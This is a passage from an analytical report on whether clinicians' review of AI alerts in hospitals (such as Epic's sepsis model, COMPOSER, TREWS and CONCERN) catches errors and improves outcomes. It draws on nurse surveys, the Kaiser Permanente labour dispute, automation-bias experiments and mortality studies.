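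Staff may also agree with a warning but be unable to act on it. Amusa and colleagues describe a Duke programme in which case managers discussed patients whom Epic's software had flagged as likely to return to hospital. Staff could intervene for only about a quarter of the flagged discharges, because they lacked resources and had few suitable options to offer.

Unlike alerts, incident reports sorted by software wait in a queue and do not interrupt anyone. A safety team that opens only the reports labelled serious will find minor events wrongly labelled serious but miss serious events labelled minor. To find any of those, the team would also have to read a sample of the reports labelled minor.

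### Hospital rules on departing from an alert

Some hospitals tell nurses how to respond to an alert. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025) instructs inpatient nurses at a health system in Maine to notify the provider for direction on the patient's care when a sepsis alert appears, and to document the notification. At San Diego, by contrast, a nurse could reply that she suspected no infection.

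Staff and hospitals sometimes disagree about what the rules require. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises an account that Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, gave to the Wall Street Journal. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, but she believed the software had not accounted for his leukaemia. She said hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an exception, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew his blood, and the test was negative for sepsis.

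UC Davis replied that such protocols are recommended, not required. It said it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly violate standards of care, and that a nurse who strongly disagrees should use her judgement and contact the doctor. In both accounts the nurse calls a doctor, but Beebe says she needed the doctor's permission, while the hospital says the final decision rests with its doctors and nurses. The negative test does not show whether the alert was justified, since doctors often order tests to rule out a dangerous condition.

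Pressure to follow an alert can also come from a colleague. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, recalls a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter, realised her kidneys were failing and refused, because the extra fluid could have ended up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The hospital declined to discuss the case but said AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it.

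Hart's refusal may have protected the patient, but it depended on his willingness to defy a senior colleague and on a doctor being nearby. These stories show that staff can feel bound by an alert, but not how often they do.

### What nurses report in surveys

In an earlier survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were against patients' interests, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Of these nurses, 17% could override the software, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31%, or about 7% of all the nurses surveyed (fewer than 80 people), were not allowed to override it.

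The union National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 members in 2024. Where hospitals used scores to predict outcomes, complications or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. Where devices used images or sound to assess patients, for example to score pain, 29% said they could not change the result.

A nurse may be free to ignore a sepsis score that she cannot change, and a hospital has good reason to preserve the original score if it wants to measure the tool's accuracy. The restriction matters more when the score itself determines something, such as staffing, because a nurse's disagreement may then have no effect. About half of the nurses said their employer used software to estimate how ill patients were and how much nursing they needed, and 69% of that half said the results did not match their own assessments.

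The union surveyed only its own members, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. It also has a clear position on AI, and called for an immediate pause on introducing it in health care in the same press release that announced the 2024 results. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the union as one of the earliest and most forceful labour opponents of AI in its members' workplaces, though the union does not reject the technology entirely.

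Black Book Research, a market-research firm, polled 202 nurses in August 2026. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. The poll also found that 55% spent more time validating or correcting outputs, 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts.

The sample is so small that, even if the firm had chosen the nurses at random, the true share who felt safe could be about seven percentage points higher or lower than 38%. The survey also covered many kinds of AI, including staffing software and tools that draft notes, so the figure is not specific to sepsis or drug alerts.

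Some of the answers nevertheless suggest how fear could weaken safety monitoring. To avoid negative flags, 52% of the nurses had changed when they recorded information or the order in which they gave care. Northern Light's sepsis alert relies on signs that nurses enter in the record, so recording them late could delay the warning. A third of the nurses said they were less willing to report a near miss, which could leave some near misses out of the reports that software sorts.

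### The dispute at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, which cares for more than nine million Californians, is in dispute with two unions over how it uses AI and other software. The California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United, represents Kaiser's nurses. The National Union of Healthcare Workers represents about 2,400 mental-health professionals in Northern California.

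Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, told Scientific American that policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. He estimated that about half the alerts are false and said the checks take nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it rigorously tests and monitors its tools, and that they support clinicians, who still make the decisions.

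The two statements can both be true, since a nurse may have to assess every alert and still be free to decide what to do about it. If Mitchell is right, the Modesto policy already amounts to mandatory case-by-case review, and he objects to the work it creates. Reviewing the alerts takes nurses' time, but if his estimate of false alarms is accurate, they are more reliable than the Epic sepsis alerts in Houston, where 69% of flagged visits did not involve sepsis.

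Seven current and former nurses on Kaiser's advice lines told The Markup (*Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care*, 2026) that managers routinely criticise them for calls longer than 15 minutes and that call length affects their monthly performance scores. Pa Vue, a nurse who has attended performance meetings as a union representative, said she had seen nurses receive lower scores for following their professional opinion instead of the software's recommendations.

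Kaiser said it does not use average call length to assess performance and that people review and oversee its call-centre tools. The statement does not cover Vue's point about software recommendations, and the company declined to answer questions about how it uses AI to evaluate nurses. Vue's account matters because a performance score can discourage nurses from disagreeing with the software even if no rule forbids it. But she represents one side in a labour dispute, and her account does not show how often this happened. AB 2575, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have barred employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding the software.

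The mental-health dispute is about whether a qualified person is involved at all. The therapists held a one-day strike in March 2026, and about 23,000 nurses joined in sympathy, according to KTVU's *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike*. Their union says licensed clinicians screened patients by phone until Kaiser replaced them with staff who need only a high-school diploma. It also objects to an app that lets patients complete their first screening without speaking to a clinician.

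World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策* reports that in July the union complained to state and federal authorities that a Kaiser algorithm recommended a level of care without oversight by a licensed clinician. Kaiser has called the union's claim that technology is replacing jobs a "false narrative" and says AI does not make care decisions. Its spokesperson did not respond to the Mercury News, World Journal's source, about the complaint. If the union is right, a patient the algorithm wrongly directs to a low level of care might not reach anyone qualified to notice the mistake.

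The nurses began negotiating a new contract in the summer and picketed 22 Kaiser facilities on 1 September. Local News Matters reported that they want a say in how Kaiser tests and introduces AI. Kaiser replied that its contract with the nurses already includes the principle that technology should support their clinical judgement, not replace it. Both sides therefore agree, at least formally, that nurses should keep their authority, but they disagree about whether nurses' working conditions allow them to use it.

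### Actual review and nominal authority

The evidence that clinicians keep the authority to decide comes mainly from contracts, policies and hospital statements, which do not show how often clinicians examine an alert before accepting or dismissing it. The best evidence that clinicians do review alerts comes from San Diego's sepsis alerts and the painkiller alerts. Duke's nurses probably did not consider each warning.

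A low override rate would not prove that review was working either. Nurses may accept an alert because they agree with it, because they fear punishment, or because they trust the software too much. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, told the Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

Hospitals could learn more from records they already keep. Patient-record software can usually show whether a clinician opened the chart before dismissing an alert, and the hospital can check later whether the patient had the condition the alert flagged. Personnel records could show whether managers had disciplined anyone after an override, but not how many nurses had followed an alert to avoid being disciplined.

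## Can a reviewer catch the system's mistakes?

Reviewers can catch some of the mistakes in the alerts they receive, but when the software misses a patient, there is no alert to review. In experiments, doctors often followed wrong advice from a computer, including on cases they had judged correctly without it. Experienced doctors did so less often. In a large experiment, explaining the computer's reasoning did not help.

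### Patients who never trigger an alert

Hundreds of American hospitals were using the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers evaluated it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity) and left 83% of the stays without sepsis unflagged (its specificity). Of the stays it flagged, 12% involved sepsis (its positive predictive value).

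For 1,000 admissions, about 70 of them with sepsis, those rates give roughly the following numbers.

| Per 1,000 admissions | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

If the law required a clinician to examine every alert, and these clinicians never made a mistake, they would dismiss the 158 false alarms and confirm the 23 true cases. The other 47 septic patients would be among the 819 patients with no alert, so the duty would not apply to them.

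Those 47 patients might still be treated, because doctors and nurses also look for sepsis without software. In the Michigan study, the model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. That is about five per 1,000 admissions, or one for every 38 alerts. A reviewer would therefore spend most of their effort on false alarms and on patients colleagues were already treating.

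A doctor who answers alerts can soon tell that most are false. Missed cases are much harder to notice, because they are spread among many doctors and nothing in daily work draws attention to a missing alert. Suppose a doctor sees three septic patients in a month. A tool with 33% sensitivity will flag at most one of them in about three-quarters of such months, but a tool with 60% sensitivity will also do so in about a third. The doctor therefore cannot reliably tell from one month which kind of tool the hospital has. Sánchez makes the same point about the Epic model, whose poor performance went unrecognised in routine use.

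Errors that affect one group of patients are even harder to notice. Tuttle and colleagues tested the revised Epic score at three hospitals in the Boston area without showing it to staff. It flagged 67% of septic patients over 69 but only 35% of those under 34. The younger group had 54 cases of sepsis across the three hospitals in eleven weeks, so a typical nurse would have seen very few of them. The small number of cases also makes the 35% figure imprecise.

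Sometimes developers design the software to predict the wrong thing. Sánchez describes an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care by using past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm missed many Black patients who needed help. Researchers found this by auditing the records of 49,618 patients. They estimated that predicting illness directly would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. As with the QRISK2 error, a doctor checking one score at a time would have had little reason to suspect the problem.

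### The revised Epic model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original, according to the 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues. The new version was more accurate at the four health systems in that study. When both versions were set to catch 60% of septic patients, the new one had a positive predictive value of 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

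Oregon Health & Science University had a sepsis rate close to that of the 2021 study. In 1,000 patient encounters there, the new version would find about 38 of 64 septic patients, miss the other 26 and raise about 112 false alarms. The investigators chose the 60% setting to compare sites, and a hospital could set a lower threshold.

The true number of patients without a usable warning is higher. Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during their first hour without a blood-count result, because the score is unreliable at that stage. This removed 15% of the septic patients in Oregon and 30% in Michigan.

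The definition of sepsis also affects how many cases a tool seems to miss. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the 2021 study said Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but the company had defined sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. The university's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original version of Epic's model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Finding such differences requires data from many patients and an agreed definition of sepsis, so it is a job for system-level oversight.

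### How wrong advice misleads clinicians

When the software does produce a wrong output, a reviewer can notice the error. Experiments on automation bias measure how often clinicians do so.

Researchers in Beijing asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn knee ligament on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with an AI tool's diagnosis and once without it. The two rounds were in random order, with a 14-day break between them. The AI raised average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. But the clinicians made 290 errors with its help, and in 132 of these (45.5%) the AI was wrong and the same clinician read the scan correctly without it. The researchers attributed those 132 errors to automation bias.

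The 45.5% is a share of the remaining errors, not of all readings. The AI misled clinicians in 132 of 8,000 readings (1.7%) and corrected them in 833 (10.4%). The cases that show whether a reviewer can catch mistakes are those in which the AI was wrong and the clinician, working alone, had been right. Clinicians switched to the wrong answer in about a quarter of these. All 20 clinicians whom the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them. A hospital should therefore be cautious about relying on its staff's assurance that they would notice a bad recommendation.

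A mammography experiment found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions changed the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly as follows.

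| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sánchez cautions that this error rate is much higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that experts are susceptible, but it is not a reliable basis for estimating how often they make mistakes in practice.

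Another experiment tested how well readers detect cancers that the AI misses. Ten readers from the NHS breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had not marked, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers apparently took the missing prompt as reassurance. If ward staff respond to a missing alert in the same way, a sepsis tool could make them less likely to recognise the 47 patients it misses. The study was small and its organisers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

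Language models can mislead doctors too. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a model's suggestions. Researchers randomly assigned some doctors to receive unaltered suggestions and others to receive suggestions with deliberate, clinically important errors in three cases. The doctors who received the errors reasoned less accurately. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Because both groups had access to suggestions, the trial compares the effect of wrong advice with that of ordinary AI advice rather than with no AI advice.

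Other people may mislead clinicians just as easily as AI does. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This matters for rules that require a second check. If a nurse calls a doctor and begins by saying that the patient has sepsis, the doctor may be less likely to question the alert than one who examines the patient first.

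### Do these results apply to ward alerts?

Most of these experiments gave doctors images or written cases, and the computer was usually right. The knee AI gave the correct diagnosis in about 91% of readings, whereas 88% of the patients that Epic's original model flagged in Michigan did not have sepsis. On a ward with a tool like Epic's, alert fatigue may therefore make nurses more likely to dismiss a correct alert than to follow a wrong one.

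The absence of an alert is more reliable than an alert. In the 1,000-admission example, 772 of the 819 patients with no alert (94%) did not have sepsis. Staff could learn from experience that patients without an alert usually don't have sepsis, so the mammography result on missed cancers may be the more relevant warning for wards. None of the experiments Sánchez describes tested this with sepsis alerts.

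Ward staff have an advantage over radiologists because they can collect new evidence. A radiologist and an image-reading AI look at the same scan, but a nurse can take another blood-pressure reading, ask how the patient feels or learn something missing from the software's data. Ward staff are therefore well placed to catch errors that a bedside check can reveal. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse, refused to give fluids because he had seen his patient's dialysis catheter.

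On the other hand, a prediction is harder to check than a mark on a scan. A radiologist can look at the marked area immediately, but a sepsis alert may come when the illness has barely begun. The revised Epic model's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the health system. A nurse who examines the patient at that point may find little wrong and dismiss a correct warning. At San Diego, the reply "no infection suspected" would then have silenced further alerts for eight hours.

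The experiments probably apply better to monitoring tools that give an answer than to those that give a warning. Software that recommends a particular drug resembles the language model in the trial, because the doctor must judge whether a specific conclusion is right. A label on an incident report resembles the suggested mammogram rating. A safety officer who sees the label "minor" before reading the report may judge the event less serious than they otherwise would, although none of these experiments used incident reports.

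### Attempts to reduce automation bias

Developers often add explanations so that clinicians can see why the software reached its result. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, researchers tested such explanations with 572 clinicians in 13 American states, using nine written cases of hospital patients. The clinicians saw predictions from either an ordinary AI model or a systematically biased one. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that the ordinary model improved diagnostic accuracy and the biased model reduced it. Image-based explanations did not prevent this loss of accuracy.

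One reason may be that many explanations are approximations, which a separate method calculates after the model has made its prediction. Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same prediction, and that a persuasive explanation may increase a clinician's trust without helping them tell whether the prediction is correct. Even an accurate explanation may not be enough to tell. A sepsis alert might correctly list a fast pulse among its reasons, but pain or bleeding can also cause a fast pulse.

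This result raises doubts about the FDA's exemption for decision-support software, which depends on whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Access to that basis may be necessary for a good review, but the experiment suggests it is not enough.

Showing clinicians how confident the AI is has also had limited success. The Beijing researchers showed a confidence level and a colour with each AI diagnosis, based on how accurate the tool had been for similar outputs. They also showed the clinicians examples of its mistakes and warned them not to depend on it completely, especially when confidence was low. The clinicians still gave up a correct answer in about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong. All of them received the display and the warning, so it is unclear from this experiment whether they would have done worse without either.

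The same problem limits the language-model trial's evidence on training. The AI-literacy course did not prevent the harm in this group, though it may have reduced it. Measuring any reduction would require a comparison with untrained doctors.

Another approach is to withhold outputs that are likely to mislead. In the Beijing experiment, the AI helped most when it was nearly certain. When it put the probability of a torn ligament between roughly 5% and 53%, clinicians were less accurate with its help than without it. The researchers calculated that hiding diagnoses in the range most likely to mislead would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. They combined each clinician's answers from the two rounds, assuming that clinicians who saw no AI diagnosis would give their unaided answers. They did not test the change in a new round of readings.

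Vanderbilt University's *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) examines a similar method, in which a second model decides when to withhold a prediction. The method is meant to protect groups of patients for whom the first model is less accurate, and the paper concludes that it can improve the joint performance of people and AI. COMPOSER applies the same principle when it labels cases unlike those in its training data "indeterminate".

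Withholding an output could create a new risk, because ward staff might take a missing score to mean that the patient is at low risk. A hospital could reduce this risk by displaying a message that no reliable prediction is available, so that staff know they have to rely on their own assessment.

Clinicians could also record their own judgement before seeing the system's output. Sánchez includes this in his description of good practice, in which a clinician forms a hypothesis first and then investigates any disagreement with the system. He presents it as part of a conceptual framework and does not claim that trials have shown it to work.

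A radiologist could easily record a judgement on a scan before seeing the software's result, but a nurse cannot do so once an alert has appeared. A hospital would have to ask nurses for their assessment at every round of routine observations, before showing them the score. This would take more time than reviewing alerts, but it would also cover patients whom the software fails to flag and record what nurses thought before the software could influence them.

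### Loss of skill

Reviewers can catch the software's errors only if they can still do the task without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied whether doctors lost that ability after four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI marks possible adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

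In examinations without AI assistance, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured.

Sánchez found no other study that directly measured this kind of loss and treats the result as an early signal. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so changes over time, seasonal variation or differences between patients could explain some of the fall. Differences between patients are a particular concern because, once AI was in routine use, the examinations that doctors still did without it may have involved a different mix of patients than before. The study also cannot show whether the doctors had lost skill, paid less attention or worked under different conditions, or whether any loss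 would last.

Even if AI caused the whole six-point fall in Poland, patients might still benefit overall while it is working. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another, of 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Both gains are larger than the fall in Poland. Loss of skill would do the most harm when the software is unavailable or misses something, because that is also when a hospital depends most on its reviewers.

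It is uncertain whether the same thing happens with ward alerts. Nurses take observations and examine patients all day whether or not a sepsis tool is running, so they keep practising many of the relevant skills. New nurses might be more vulnerable, because they may never have learned to recognise deterioration without a score. The Polish study included only experienced doctors, so it provides no evidence about new staff.

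### Clinicians, AI and both together

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of successful human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. The least demanding requires a person to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The next requires the person to detect the system's errors and intervene. The most demanding requires people and AI together to do better than either could alone. Gaube and colleagues also warn that human overseers can introduce new errors, so adding a reviewer does not guarantee an improvement.

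Three of the available experiments allow a comparison of clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together.

| Task and measure | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, accuracy | 87.2% | 96.4% | 90.9% |
| Written diagnostic cases, median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Lung-cancer plans, score out of 100 | 53 | 66 | About 85 |

Only the knee experiment reached the highest level, and the breakdown of its 8,000 readings shows why. Clinicians who had been wrong on their own switched to the right answer about 97% of the time when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, clinicians using it still gave the right answer about two-thirds of the time.

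The written cases come from a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. They gave 50 doctors either ordinary reference material or the same material plus GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Access to the model made little difference to the doctors' scores, although the model scored much higher by itself. The trial did not measure why, but the doctors may have asked the model poor questions or rejected correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a doctor who needs help with a case may also struggle to judge the help.

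In the preprint *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap. They asked 250 doctors to write treatment plans and scored each plan against requirements set by senior specialists. Doctors wrote fuller plans with AI than without it, but the system's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the doctors it assisted. The score measures a plan's contents rather than patient outcomes, and doctors may leave out steps that seem too obvious to write down. Several authors also work for the technology company Medlinker.

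*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which clinicians used AMIE, an experimental diagnostic system, to work out the possible diagnoses in difficult cases. They did better than clinicians who worked unaided or used ordinary search tools. This suggests that language models can sometimes help doctors diagnose, despite the poor result with GPT-4.

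The strongest evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where a trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and the scan-reading workload fell by 44%. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Automation bias may still have caused some errors, but the benefits of the AI outweighed them. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists added.

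For some narrow tasks, developers have removed the reviewer. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, an AI system checked for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. It identified 87.2% of the patients who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. The case for a reviewer is weaker with such a tool than with the original Epic model. If a hospital had treated every patient the Epic model flagged without checking further, about 158 of every 181 treated would not have had sepsis.

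None of these comparisons used ward alerts. A hospital could make this comparison for ward alerts by first running a sepsis tool silently while nurses recorded their own assessments, then showing the alerts on randomly chosen wards. The silent period would measure the software and the nurses separately on the same patients. The later period would show whether nurses who saw the alerts recognised more cases of sepsis, including those the software missed.

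## Do patients do better when a person reviews the alerts?

Several hospital systems have recorded fewer deaths after staff began responding to computer alerts, but the studies do not show how much of the improvement came from a person reviewing the alert. Most compared an alert followed by a response with no alert, so they measured the combined effect of the software, the reviewer and the treatment.

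| System | Who handles the output | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor (Kaiser Permanente) | Remote nurse, then hospital nurse, then doctor | Hospitals not yet using it | Deaths 16% lower |
| COMPOSER (San Diego) | Emergency nurse, then doctor | Forecast based on earlier months | Deaths 17% lower |
| TREWS (Johns Hopkins) | Clinician who evaluates the alert | Patients whose alerts waited over three hours | Deaths 18.7% lower |
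| CONCERN (two health systems) | Ward team that sees an hourly score | Units without the score | Deaths 35.6% lower |
| NEWS alert (Duke) | Ward nurse | Period before the alert | No clear change |
| Deterioration alert (Barnes-Jewish) | Rapid-response team | Same alert, hidden | No clear change |

The systems cannot be ranked by these percentages, because the studies counted deaths among different groups of patients. The Kaiser study counted deaths among patients who reached the alert threshold, the San Diego study among everyone with sepsis, and the CONCERN trial among all patients on the units.

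### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Between 2016 and 2019, Kaiser introduced the Advance Alert Monitor at 19 hospitals in Northern California. Every hour, the software estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. It raises an alert when the risk reaches 8%, which produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. At that threshold, it catches 49% of the patients who deteriorate.

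*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme in which alerts go to a specially trained remote nurse instead of ward staff. The remote nurse reads the patient's chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor can start a rescue plan, ask for an urgent palliative-care consultation, or do both. The remote nurse then follows the case to make sure the hospital keeps to the programme's standards.

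The study compared two groups of hospital stays in which a patient reached the threshold: 15,487 after the hospital had started the programme and 28,462 before. The patient died within 30 days in 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second. After the researchers adjusted for age, severity of illness and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme, with a plausible range of 10% to 22%. That amounts to about three fewer deaths per 1,000 ward patients, including those who never triggered an alert.

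Kaiser did not randomly assign patients, and it chose the starting order of 16 of the 19 hospitals for practical reasons. Staggered start dates help separate the programme's effect from a general improvement in care. However, the first four hospitals accounted for 60% of the stays in the programme group, so the result depends heavily on them.

Escobar and colleagues also looked for changes in care that could explain the lower mortality. They found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments patients received, or whether patients changed their wishes about resuscitation. The records did not show exactly what clinicians did after each alert, or when, so earlier treatment may have gone undetected. The researchers, most of whom worked for Kaiser, could not rule out that a broad change in the hospitals' culture had lowered mortality.

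Duke's deterioration alert, which used the NEWS score, went straight to ward nurses. Amusa and colleagues report that the combined risk of death or transfer to intensive care was 6% lower at one hospital and 10% lower at the other after the alert was introduced, but both results were compatible with no effect. Kaiser's remote nurses may have contributed to the difference between the two programmes, but so may its different score and its rapid-response nurses, who worked around the clock and had no regular patients of their own.

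### What the San Diego figures measure

During COMPOSER's first five months at San Diego, where emergency nurses decided whether to involve a doctor, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital. A statistical model predicted that 11.4% would have died without the software. Boussina and colleagues calculate that 22 more patients survived than expected.

More than half of that benefit depends on the forecast. Mortality was 10.3% before the launch, so the actual fall was 0.8 percentage points. The other 1.1 points come from the model's forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. The forecast may be right, since the model allowed for seasonal effects and for how ill patients were, but it could not be checked against a department without COMPOSER because both emergency departments were using it.

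Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. However, more complete care could plausibly explain the fall, since 53.4% of septic patients received all the recommended care, compared with an expected 48.4%.

A Canadian study of another deterioration alert, CHARTwatch, accounted better for changes over time. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the study compared general-medicine wards with specialist wards that had no alerts during the same period. It still compared having the whole programme with not having it, so it can't isolate the effect of a person reviewing the alerts.

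### Why faster confirmation does not prove that review saves lives

The study of TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, comes closer to isolating the effect of the review. When TREWS flags a patient for possible sepsis, a clinician records an evaluation in the system. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

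The 2022 outcome study compared septic patients who had all triggered an alert from the same software. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when it went unconfirmed for longer.

But nobody assigned patients to a fast or slow response. Freethink notes that patients whose alerts were not confirmed promptly may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could have affected their survival with or without an alert. Suppose, in an invented example, that two wards each have 100 flagged patients with sepsis and that confirming an alert makes no difference to survival. The well-staffed ward confirms 80 alerts promptly, and 10% of its patients die. The short-staffed ward confirms 40 promptly. Its patients wait longer for all their care, and 20% of them die as a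 result.

| Deaths / patients | Confirmed promptly | Confirmed late |
|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed ward | 8 / 80 | 2 / 20 |
| Short-staffed ward | 8 / 40 | 12 / 60 |
| Both wards | 16 / 120 (13.3%) | 14 / 80 (17.5%) |

Mortality is 24% lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly, even though confirmation had no effect on survival. Within each ward, patients die at the same rate with or without prompt confirmation.

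Researchers can correct for such differences if they have measured them, and the TREWS team tried to control for as many as possible. But a patient record rarely shows how busy a nurse was. The error could also run the other way and hide a real benefit of review. If clinicians respond first to the patients who look sickest, the group with prompt confirmation will include more people who were likely to die.

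San Diego's records illustrate how a nurse's response to an alert can reflect the patient's situation. Patients received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner when the nurse promised to notify the doctor than when the nurse closed the alert without a reply. The difference was about 19 hours when the nurse replied that tests or treatment were already under way, even though the alert can hardly have prompted that care.

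Later accounts sometimes omit this distinction. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* says that a "prospective multisite trial" of TREWS showed reduced mortality. The study was prospective and covered several sites, but it recorded how quickly clinicians responded rather than assigning them to respond faster or slower.

### What randomised trials have compared

The strongest recent result, published in 2025, comes from CONCERN. Nurses often notice that a patient is paler or slightly confused before the vital signs change, so they check that patient more often. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that CONCERN uses the timing and frequency of these checks to calculate an hourly risk score.

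The trial randomly assigned hospital units, not individual patients, to use the score or continue with usual care. It covered 74 units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports in-hospital mortality of 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The professional association AMIA reports a 35.6% lower risk of death and hospital stays more than half a day shorter. The raw percentages imply a reduction of about 42%, so AMIA's lower figure is presumably statistically adjusted.

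Patients on the CONCERN units also had a 24.9% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care, according to CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, an account from a university that took part. It attributes the increase to staff acting in time on signs of deterioration. This explanation is consistent with the lower mortality, but more transfers also mean more demand for intensive-care beds. At Kaiser, by contrast, flagged patients were 9% less likely to enter intensive care when the programme was in place.

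CU Anschutz also quotes a researcher as saying that 12% more people left hospital alive. This figure probably reflects how quickly patients went home. More than 99% of patients survived in both groups, so the proportion of survivors could not have risen by 12%.

Unlike the other systems, CONCERN starts from a nurse's concern and makes it visible to the rest of the team. The trial is good evidence for combining nurses' judgement with software, but it does not test whether someone should have to review each score. Amusa and colleagues, discussing the preprint, also caution that other improvement projects may have been running at the same time.

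In an older trial, the same software either sent its alerts to the rapid-response team or hid them. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) covered 571 patients on eight medical wards at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis. Among patients whose alerts reached the team, 17.8% went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of the others. Hospital deaths did not change either, although Escobar and colleagues note that stays were shorter.

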